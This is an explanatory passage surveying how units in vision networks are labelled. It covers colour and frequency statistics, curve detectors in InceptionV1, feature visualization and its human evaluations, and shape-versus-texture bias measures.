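These measures separate some patterns well and others badly. The table gives their values for four black-and-white patches, each 32 pixels wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. The values were computed with windows of 8 × 8 pixels and *r* = 8.

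| Patch | Local variance | High-frequency energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chequerboard with 1-pixel squares | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Chequerboard with 8-pixel squares that match the windows | 0 | 0.16 |
| One vertical edge on a border between windows | 0 | 0.04 |
| The same edge, moved 4 pixels sideways | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Both measures pick out the fine chequerboard. The coarse one is just as much a texture, since its pattern repeats, but its local variance equals that of a single edge. Averaging over many patches would reduce the effects of chance alignment but not remove the dependence on scale, so "high-variance unit" or "high-frequency unit" is a safer name than "texture unit".

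Edge structure is usually a comparison between two images. First compute an edge map for each, for example the size of the brightness change at every pixel, *E* = √(*G<sub>h</sub>*² + *G<sub>v</sub>*²), where *G<sub>h</sub>* and *G<sub>v</sub>* are the horizontal and vertical changes. Then compare the maps *a* and *b* using the structural similarity index (SSIM):

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

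Here μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ<sub>ab</sub> the covariance of the two maps, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. The measure shows whether an edit preserved the outlines, but it cannot score a patch without another to compare it with.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, make the second image themselves by smoothing each picture to remove fine detail while keeping strong edges. They then compute the SSIM between the original and the smoothed copy. A collection of sketches scored 0.999 on average, and photographs of dogs scored 0.699.

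These scores partly predicted how a network would perform. Compared with a standard network, one designed to rely more on shape was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on the sketches and 26.5 points less accurate on the dogs. A collection of textures scored 0.709, almost the same as the dogs, but the shape-biased network was 0.2 points more accurate on it. Relying more on shape can therefore affect accuracy very differently on collections with similar statistics. The scores also describe whole collections of images, so they do not sort units.

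### A shape–texture index built from contours

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, combine edge direction and contour form in one number. They find the edges in an image region, thin them to lines one pixel wide, and split these into segments. Orientation coherence, *R*, measures how far the *N* segments point the same way. If segment *j* runs at angle θ<sub>j</sub> from its start to its end, then

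$$R = \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_j} \right|$$

This treats each segment as an arrow of length one and takes the length of the average arrow. Tortuosity, *T*, is the length of a segment divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, averaged over the segments. The Shape–Texture Index is

$$\mathrm{STI} = R - \left(1 - e^{-\alpha(T-1)}\right)$$

where α is a positive constant that sets how heavily winding contours count. Straight, aligned edges give a value near +1, which the paper interprets as shape. Winding edges in many directions give a value near −1, which it interprets as texture.

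Even for simple patterns, the index can depart from the ordinary meanings of "texture" and "shape". Parallel stripes are a standard example of a texture, but when all the segments are traced in the same direction, *R* = 1, *T* is close to 1 and the index is close to +1. The outline of a ball is a shape, but if it is traced as one segment that ends next to where it began, *R* = 1, *T* is very large and the index is close to 0. The formula for *R* also makes parallel lines cancel out when they are traced in opposite directions. The usual remedy is to double the angles before averaging.

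Wang and colleagues computed the index for the image regions that most affected a model of a whole population of neurons, so their result does not label any single neuron or unit in a vision model. They used recordings of about 10,000 neurons at a time from the primary visual cortex of mice looking at photographs. They trained one network on the images and another on the recordings so that both produced matching feature maps. They then covered small parts of each image to find the regions, about six per image, that most affected the image network's map. Most of the index values for those regions were near zero, with a broad spread in both directions.

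### Families sorted by hand

A researcher can also start from the units and look for categories among them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that people can understand most units in InceptionV1, a 2014 CNN trained on ImageNet, if they study them closely enough. In a companion survey, the same team sorted all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families. They looked at each unit's top-activating images, synthesised images, and the earlier and later units connected to it.

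The first layers contain mostly edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors. Detectors for lines, small curves and corners appear in the third layer, and detectors for fur, eyes and the boundaries of objects appear in the fifth. The detectors form families, which often contain a dozen or so units that respond to the same pattern at different angles or in different colours.

Their unit 372, in layer mixed3b, shows how this can differ from automatic naming. Network Dissection's best match for the unit was "cat", while the team thought it detected whiskers pointing left. Both labels could accurately describe what the unit's activity correlates with, since most photographs of whiskers are photographs of cats. But such an early layer can more plausibly detect whiskers than cats, and "whiskers" explains why the unit prefers one direction. Many other units in this layer looked to the team like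 curve or boundary detectors but matched objects only weakly.

The hand-made families also do not match the colour index. One unit in mixed3a, the fourth of the five layers, responds to the absence of colour. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour suppresses it. The patches that activate it most are grey, which would give it an index near 0, the same as a unit unaffected by colour. One family that the team had not expected responds to patches with fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. High-frequency energy computed over the whole patch stays the same if the two sides are swapped, so it cannot distinguish members of this family from one another.

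This second family also shows that what a unit responds to can differ from its role. These units respond to frequency contrast, but the network appears to use them as evidence of a boundary. *Zoom In* describes them as one of several cues that later layers use to find the boundaries of objects, especially against a blurred background. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that they also respond to changes of detail where there is no boundary.

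The team suspected that some of its families of units were real, but said many others were categories of convenience or ones it had little confidence in. It wrote an entire article about some units but spent only a few minutes on others. Many units in mixed3b fitted no neat category, because they were too complex for a simple visual description and not yet specific to any object.

### Categories from entropy and from weights

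Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, sorted units without asking what they respond to. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, mostly on images of one class, the hognose snake. For each image, they treated a position in row *i* and column *j* of the activation map as a link between points *i* and *j*. They added links in order of activation until the links formed a loop around a hole, and recorded how many this took. If *P(n)* is the share of images that needed *n* links, the unit's feature entropy is

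$$H = -\sum_n P(n) \log P(n)$$

A unit that needs the same number of links for every snake has an entropy of 0. Zhao and Zhang assume that such regularity means the unit has extracted something common to the class. They rank units by the share of images in which a loop appears within 50 links, divided by the unit's entropy.

Ablation supported the ranking. The intact network recognised 58% of the snake images, but only 9% after the team removed the 17 highest-ranked units. When they removed units from the bottom of the ranking instead, accuracy rose to 92% with 96% of the units gone. However, every test image in this experiment showed a snake, so a damaged network that labelled almost everything a snake would also score well.

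Zhao and Zhang then added units in order of rank and tracked accuracy on training and test images. "Core" units raised accuracy on both, "overfitted" units only on training images, "generalizing" units only on test images, and "confusing" units on neither. These categories describe how the model uses a unit, which no colour or frequency score provides, but they do not identify the visual property the unit contributes. They also depend on the class, and Zhao and Zhang point out that a confusing unit for snakes may be a core unit for another class.

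In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) sorted the filters of depthwise convolutions by their weights alone, without using images or activations. Each filter in a depthwise convolution reads only one channel of the previous layer, so its weights form a single small grid, or kernel. For each of two kernel sizes, they gathered more than a million kernels from trained networks and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each kernel as one number between 0 and 1. They then decoded evenly spaced numbers back into kernels, looked at the resulting spectrum and named ten stretches of it by hand.

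Most kernels had a bright centre with a dark surround, the reverse, a cross, or one bright side and one dark side. In one version of ConvNeXt V2, 97% of kernels closely matched one of these patterns, compared with 57% in ConvMixer. Kernels from ordinary convolutions had no such visible structure.

The same patterns recur in many separately trained networks, which is good evidence that people did not merely impose them. A small experiment also suggests that the patterns are useful. When the team started ConvMixer's training from them instead of the usual random weights, accuracy after 50 rounds was 69.0% rather than 66.4%, though they ran the comparison only once. But a kernel's pattern describes an operation on the channel it reads. Deep in the network, a centre-surround kernel could be picking out an isolated patch of green or an isolated eye, depending on what that channel responds to.

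### Ten curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest test of one family. It studies ten units in mixed3b and argues that curves themselves cause the units to respond, that the units respond to curves regardless of colour, texture and brightness, that they have no meaningful second function, and that together they cover every orientation. The table combines this evidence with related arguments from *Zoom In*.

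| Evidence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Images synthesised to activate each unit | They always contained curves | Low, because the process is automatic |
| Photographs from every level of activation | Strong responses went with clear curves, weak ones with flat or tilted curves | Low |
| Hand-sorting of over 800 images, without seeing activations | The categories separated well by activation | High, and done for one unit only |
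| Drawn curves and angles | Some curves drove a unit 24 standard deviations above its average, and rounder angles drove it harder | Low to run, but only after someone has a hypothesis to draw |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's response faded, its neighbour's rose | Low |
| Tracing a response to the previous layer | Curves caused the response, even in photographs of clocks | Moderate |
| Weights coming in | Earlier lines and curves build the later curves | High, because someone must first understand the earlier units |
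| Weights going out | Detectors of circles, spirals and 3D curvature use the units | High, for the same reason |
| Weights set by hand | An artificial version detected curves | Very high |

The last test is unusually demanding. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that hand-built curve units responded much like the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations. Rohin Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that the hand-built network had about 50,000 parameters and handled colour and texture less well than the original.

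The team expected the study to take a week, and it took months. But they say they understood the basics at first glance, from synthesised images and photographs. For this family of units, then, the quick inspection pointed to the right label, and the longer study ruled out alternatives and explained the mechanism. It was a favourable case, because curves are easy to draw and the units are only a few layers from the input.

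Even so, the fit was imperfect. The unit they studied most closely was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When they weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. Tracing the responses did reveal faint curves in many images that they had missed when sorting by hand, but errors and noise would still have to explain nearly half of the output. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also alter the response sharply.

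The ten units also left gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for detectors at the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Some of these directions responded to curves at the missing angles. A unit that the earlier team had called a "double curve" detector split mainly into two single-curve directions and one double-curve direction. The double-curve direction weakened as Gorton forced the autoencoder to use fewer directions at a time. These are selected examples, but they suggest that "curve detector" is a real category whose members are not always single units.

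### When a category is more than a convenience

Any score can divide units into groups, but a grouping is informative when it predicts something that wasn't used to create it. The curve family meets this standard because people recognised it from images and then correctly predicted responses to drawings and the behaviour of hand-set weights. The rival labels for unit 372 also lead to different predictions. If the unit detects left-pointing whiskers, a few drawn lines fanning out to the left should activate it and a cat seen from behind should not.

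A label is better supported when independent methods agree on it. If units with high colour scores also changed their responses when images were converted to greyscale, and received most of their input from earlier colour detectors, the label "colour unit" would no longer depend on one formula and its cut-off. Finding similar units in other networks would further support the label, although networks trained on the same photographs could share a response to the same accidental correlation.

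Even a real family of units need not have a single role. The curve study comes closest to establishing such a role by following the outgoing weights, but none of the tests in the table involves removing the ten units and measuring which images the network then gets wrong. Olah and colleagues argue that later detectors use these units to detect circles and spirals. If so, removing them should reduce accuracy on classes that depend on rounded outlines more than removing ten other equally active units from the same layer would.

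The colour index would need a similar test. If VGG-M uses the high-scoring units in a layer for colour, zeroing them should reduce accuracy more on colour photographs than on greyscale copies, and zeroing the same number of low-scoring units should not produce this difference.

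## Images synthesised to activate a unit

In the curve study, the label came from images synthesised to activate each unit. Researchers call this technique activation maximisation and its product a feature visualization. The technique needs no probe dataset or list of words, but it requires assumptions about what an image should look like, and these affect what people see.

### Climbing from noise

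Let *s(x)* be the unit's activation on image *x*. For a channel, this is usually the average over its activation map. The method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big( s(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

where *R(x)* is a penalty on unnatural-looking images, called a regulariser, and λ sets its strength. The weights of the network stay fixed and only the pixels change.

1. Start with random noise.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on *s* − λ*R*.
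3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises *s* − λ*R*.
4. Repeat until it stops rising.

For a filter in the first layer, the activation at one position is a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient with respect to those pixels is the filter. Gradient ascent from noise therefore produces a picture of the filter's weights. This does not hold for deeper units, because their gradients generally depend on the image as well as the weights.

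Without a regulariser, the search usually fails. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that it produces fine, meaningless patterns that nonetheless activate the unit strongly. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with changes that people barely notice but that make a network misclassify them. The article describes three kinds of remedy:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also suppress real edges.
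- **Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can grow.
- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a generative model considers realistic. These give the most lifelike results, but it can be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generative model.

Suppose a unit responds equally to a coarse wave that repeats twice across the image and a fine one that repeats 16 times. Each wave of strength *a* adds *wa* to the activation and λ*f*²*a*² to the penalty, where *f* is the number of repeats. Activation minus penalty is greatest when *a* = *w* / (2λ*f*²), so the visualization shows the coarse wave 64 times as strongly as the fine one. Anyone looking at it would wrongly conclude that the unit prefers coarse patterns.

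*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the same effect in terms of probability. The synthesised image is the most probable one under a distribution proportional to exp(*s* − λ*R*), so the penalty acts as an unstated assumption about which images are likely.

*DEXTER* (2025) relies on a much stronger assumption. It adjusts the text prompt of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, until the resulting pictures activate the chosen neurons. The pictures look realistic, but they are limited to what a short prompt can describe, and many inner units respond to patterns that have no name.

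It also matters which run's image is chosen. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known to respond to faces, repeated runs gave face-like images, but the clearest face was not the image with the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This is reasonable when the region's preference is already known, but with an unlabelled unit, experimenters may choose the image that best fits their guess.

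### What synthesis can add to photographs

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. For example, if a channel responds to photographs of green lawns, more such photographs cannot show whether green or grass activates it. Optimisation starts from noise and changes the image to raise the activation, so in principle blades of grass will appear only if they raise it.

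One of its examples is a unit whose visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The team then synthesised several images at once, adding a diversity term to make them differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

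The first visualization in this example suggested the wrong label, so relying on a single one is risky. The diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, because it pushes the images to differ. For another unit, it produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that the unit is polysemantic.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Someone who has learned what a unit responds to should be able to predict which of two new photographs will activate it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel, either synthesised images or ImageNet photographs, and then chose between two other photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it weakly.

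In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no references did little better. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs. Channels selected because they looked easy to interpret gave slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. This is evidence against the common suspicion that published visualizations look informative only because researchers pick the best units.

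So visualizations carry information about units. But the test gives photographs an advantage, because the two images participants choose between are also photographs. If the references show lawns and one of the choices is a lawn, a participant can answer correctly without knowing whether green, grass or open sky activates the unit. The claimed strength of visualizations is that they distinguish these possibilities, which the test does not require.

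### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image affects a channel's activation. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more. Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition.

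| What participants saw, or rule applied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised references | 67% |
| Other references (photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised images) | 66–67% |
| No references | 60% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area where pixels vary least | 63% |

The blurred photographs, which left only the most important patch sharp, helped no more than the ordinary ones, even though the blurring should have made the cause easier to see. Two researchers who had designed the task also took it and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

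The last row is an image statistic that takes little compute and uses no information about the unit, yet it came within four points of people who had studied the unit's visualizations. Much of what participants got right probably came from knowing which parts of a photograph usually matter.

A test that uses a large square may miss precise knowledge of what a unit responds to. If the square covers a dog's whole face, for example, knowing that the unit responds to eyes in particular doesn't help. Results also varied between units, and people did well on one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. Still, synthesised images had no detectable advantage over photographs, even on a task chosen to suit them.

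### Newer and larger models

The same laboratory later tested whether better models have units that are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the earlier task of choosing between two photographs to 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The team collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

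With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for each of the nine models. Synthesised images helped less for every model. Neither model size nor training data made units easier to understand, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthesised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, as earlier researchers had predicted, but photographs were still far better.

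Part of the gap may come from the method rather than the models, since researchers had developed most visualisation settings on GoogLeNet. The team tried to correct for this by automatically tuning the number of steps and the diversity term for each unit. Vision transformers also had no generally accepted method for visualising units at the time. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) has since proposed one method for both CNNs and transformers that covers intermediate layers.

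A small change in difficulty affected accuracy much more than which model was used. For two of the models, the team replaced the most extreme photographs that people chose between with ones from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographic references and almost to chance with synthesised ones, so people had learned to recognise little beyond the unit's extremes. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered smoothly, with no sign that the unit switched to a different kind of response.

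Such tests are also expensive. The team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. A cheap labelling method loses much of its appeal if every label needs checking this way.

### Networks altered to mislead

A visualization can be clear to everyone and still misrepresent the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering networks so that their visualizations changed while their behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same.

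Their first method exploits the fact that synthesised images are easy to tell from photographs at every stage of the search. Suppose unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. The team added a small classifier, *E*, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. They then built a new unit, *A*, which in simplified form computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

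where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and *k* is a very large number.

| Input | *E* | Doughnut part | Feather part | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | *F* | *F* |
| Synthesised image | 0 | *D* | 0 | *D* |

On photographs, *A* responds only to feathers. During activation maximisation, the gradient comes only from *D*, so the search produces an image of a doughnut. The team manipulated every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 this way and made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. It fell because the classifier that separates photographs from synthesised images sometimes confused the two.

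The second method needs no classifier. The team added filters to a layer of ResNet-50 whose thresholds were so high that no training photograph activated them. Visualizations usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so they triggered the added filters. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

These demonstrations matter most for audits. A company that wanted to hide something from a regulator could in theory supply a network like this, although Geirhos and colleagues think this would rarely be plausible. The demonstrations show that a unit's visualization need not match its response to photographs, but they don't show how often the two differ in networks that nobody has tampered with.

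### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs and visualisations. They used units in the last layer, where each unit's correct label is known. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats.

The similarity of two images at each layer was measured by the correlation between the activations they produced, scaled so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity between a photograph and an image synthesised for the same class was close to 0. For example, an image synthesised for "cat" produced activations no more similar to those of a cat photograph than a photograph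 of a pizza did. Similarity rose only in the last third of the network.

Missing backgrounds seem unlikely to explain a score near zero over so much of the network. Photographs of one class share backgrounds and lighting as well as objects, so a good visualization, which should leave out the backgrounds, scores lower on this check. But a cat picture should still share ears, paws and fur with photographs of cats, and these should produce some similarity in the middle layers.

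The check covered one visualization method and only the last layer of one network, so it does not show that visualizations of the early curve detectors are equally misleading. Other tests have confirmed the label given to those detectors.

### What the highest point of a function leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any method of this type can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image and returns a number, and assume that the method correctly finds the images that give the highest and lowest values of *f*, along with those values. They then examine how well someone could use this information to predict *f(x)* for a new image *x*.

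Always guessing the midpoint between the function's highest and lowest values gives an error of at most half the range. The team proved that, without further knowledge of the function, no method of using the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error. This remains true if the function is known to be a trained neural network, or one in which brightening a pixel never lowers the output. For these functions, no such method can even guarantee correctly telling whether *f(x)* is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

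Two units that look at only two pixels show why. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both units, *f* and *g*, reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. If only the first pixel is white, *f* gives 0.9 and *g* gives 0.1. The visualizations show whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the unit's activation, but not by how much.

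Guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with one input. If the output is known to change slowly enough between similar images, it is also possible to tell whether the output for a new image is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

These worst-case results cover every possible input, including noise, and assume that the person knows nothing about the unit's weights or its responses to photographs. Visualizations can still be useful on average, as the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows. But a visualization alone is not sufficient evidence for a label, however well the optimisation works.

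### Visualizations as variable names

Before most of this criticism appeared, Olah and colleagues sorted InceptionV1's early units into families. They used visualizations to represent the units but said they did not mean the pictures to capture everything a unit does. They compared a visualization to a variable name in a computer program.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares reading the weights between two layers to understanding a compiled program. An engineer names the program's stored values to keep track of them. Pictures can identify units in the same way, and they are easier to remember than a label like "unit 409". In one example, visualising the weights at each position of a car detector showed windows at the top and wheels below.

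This is a good answer to the objection that a visualization is incomplete, because names are always incomplete, but a weaker answer to the objection that it may be wrong. If the "wheel" unit actually responds to any dark circle, the diagram will look more like a car detector than the weights justify. The 2017 article also went beyond naming units. It said that optimisation could help people "understand what a model is really looking for", and the experiments count mainly against this stronger claim.

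Researchers can still use visualizations to decide what to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, as in the curve study.

Synthesised images can also serve as experimental stimuli. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) synthesised images that a model predicted would activate particular brain regions, then showed some of them to people in a scanner. The images did activate the intended regions. This was a real test because the synthesis did not use the brain's responses to these images. Checking that an image activates the unit it was synthesised to activate is not a comparable test, because the synthesis already used that unit's activation.

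### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are designed to keep synthesised images closer to the network's usual inputs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distributions of activations produced by real photographs instead of maximising a unit's activation. For an inner unit, the method collects 50 photograph patches that activate the unit strongly and records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed. It then adjusts a noise image until the image produces similar distributions. The method gives more weight to activations that contribute more to the unit, so grass behind a bird should have little influence on the image synthesised for a beak detector.

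The team had 42 people take a version of the test with covered images, using nine inner units of ResNet-50. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO, an improved form of activation maximisation from 2023, and 87% with the method from the 2017 article. Participants in the 2021 experiment were right only 67% of the time with that last method, so the new questions were probably easier. A more important limitation is that nobody saw photographs as references, so the experiment doesn't show whether VITAL's images, which are built from top-activating patches, are any more useful than the patches themselves.

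VITAL would probably do better on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check, but its objective rewards similar activations in earlier layers, so a good score would be weaker evidence than for other methods. In another of the team's tests, the two older methods usually failed at their basic aim of maximising activation, because their images activated inner units less than the 50 photographs that activate those units most.

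*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes sampling many images instead of searching for one extreme. It draws them from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where *p(x)* is a generative model's estimate of how likely an image is among natural photographs and β controls how strongly the samples favour high activation. The paper tested this on 100 directions that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO. Clarity is not accuracy, though, and a strong model of natural images will tend to produce clear pictures. The paper acknowledges that its method may miss evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural.

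*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) raises or lowers one feature's value instead of searching for an image. It then reconstructs the picture and looks for what consistently changes. A model given the resulting image pairs, along with images that activate the feature strongly and weakly, writes a one-sentence description. The description is again tested by using it to choose which of two images activates the feature more. Changing the feature directly is a step towards causal evidence, but a reconstructed picture shows what the feature contributes to an image, which may differ from how a classifier's later layers use it.

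## What "shape" and "texture" labels measure

All the methods described so far assign a label, and they depend on premise 1, that the statistic measures the property the label names. "Shape" and "texture" are two of the most common labels for vision models, and researchers have measured them in several ways that give different answers. Most of these measurements describe whole networks, so they help clarify what the labels mean but reveal much less about any single unit.

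### A cat with elephant skin

In 2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* tested whether CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture. CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which could mean that they rely on texture or simply that they weren't trained on such pictures. To separate these explanations, the paper used cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs and combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

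1. Collect 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Collect 48 pictures of textures, three per category, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side.
2. Replace any picture that one of the four networks under test gets wrong.
3. Combine pairs by style transfer. This technique adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its surface patterns match another, comparing both inside a trained CNN.
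4. Make five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations, 1,280 in all, and leave out of the analysis those whose shape and texture come from the same category.
5. Ask the networks and ten people to choose one of the 16 categories for each image. People see it for a fraction of a second and then click on an icon.

If *n<sub>s</sub>* answers name the category of the shape and *n<sub>t</sub>* name the category of the texture, then

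$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant".

The team also tried a cruder conflict, cutting an object's silhouette out of a sheet of texture. People still mostly chose the shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

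Training can reverse the bias. The team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this collection, called Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reached a shape bias of 62% with more ordinary changes, namely distorted colours, blur, noise, milder cropping and longer training. They also trained networks on pictures of large letters built from small ones, designed so that naming the large letter was as hard as naming the small ones. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from the training images and how people prepare them, and much less from convolution itself.

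### What the ratio leaves out

The shape bias ratio excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. Hermann and colleagues report the shape and texture counts separately. Their standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It named neither in the remaining 40%.

Shape bias can also rise when shape recognition has barely improved. In one of their experiments, half of the training images went through a filter that picks out edges, and shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. Correct shape answers increased only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. If shape answers had stayed at 11.7%, the bias would still have reached 11.7 / (11.7 + 38.9) = 23.1%, so about two-thirds of the increase came from the drop in texture answers.

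Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same point with an extreme case. A model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same 80% shape bias as one that names 80% of shapes and 20% of textures, although the second model recognises ten times as many of both.

### Leaks, imbalance and restricted answers

Kim and colleagues also question the cue-conflict images, because style transfer separates "content" from "style" using the internal activity of a CNN, and this division need not match what people mean by shape and texture. They ranked classes by how well models recognised them in cue-conflict images, and compared this with a ranking for pure shape images. Accuracy on the shape cue tracked accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the cue seems to preserve local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the texture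 cue also tracked accuracy on the shape images to some extent, which suggests that the texture cue contained shape information too, as expected when the "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles.

Style transfer doesn't control how strong each cue is. In one image, a keyboard disappears almost completely under elephant skin. When people had to name both cues, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The original result may therefore be partly explained by people choosing the shape because they could not tell what the texture was. In the 2018 study, people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and name the texture, which fits this explanation as well as a strong preference for shape.

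Their third objection is that the test restricts which answers a network can give. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image with the shape of a cat. If the list contains only cats and dogs, the test records "cat" and counts it as a use of shape, although the network's top answer was "rabbit". For the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, restricting the answers raised average accuracy from 4% to 20% on shapes and from 21% to 30% on textures. It raised the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 from 19% to 22%, but lowered that of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand strong adversarial changes from 90% to 74%.

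### Testing each cue by itself

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate images for shape and texture instead of images in which the two conflict. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For the shape classes, a program blurs away the object's surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture classes, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. Each class has 300 images, and people removed the bad ones.

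The score for shape is

$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the position of the correct class in the model's ranking of all its classes. A correct class in first place scores 1, in second place 0.5 and in hundredth place 0.01. Texture-Sens uses the same formula on the texture images. Researchers can still divide one score by the sum of both to get a preference, but they also have the two scores themselves.

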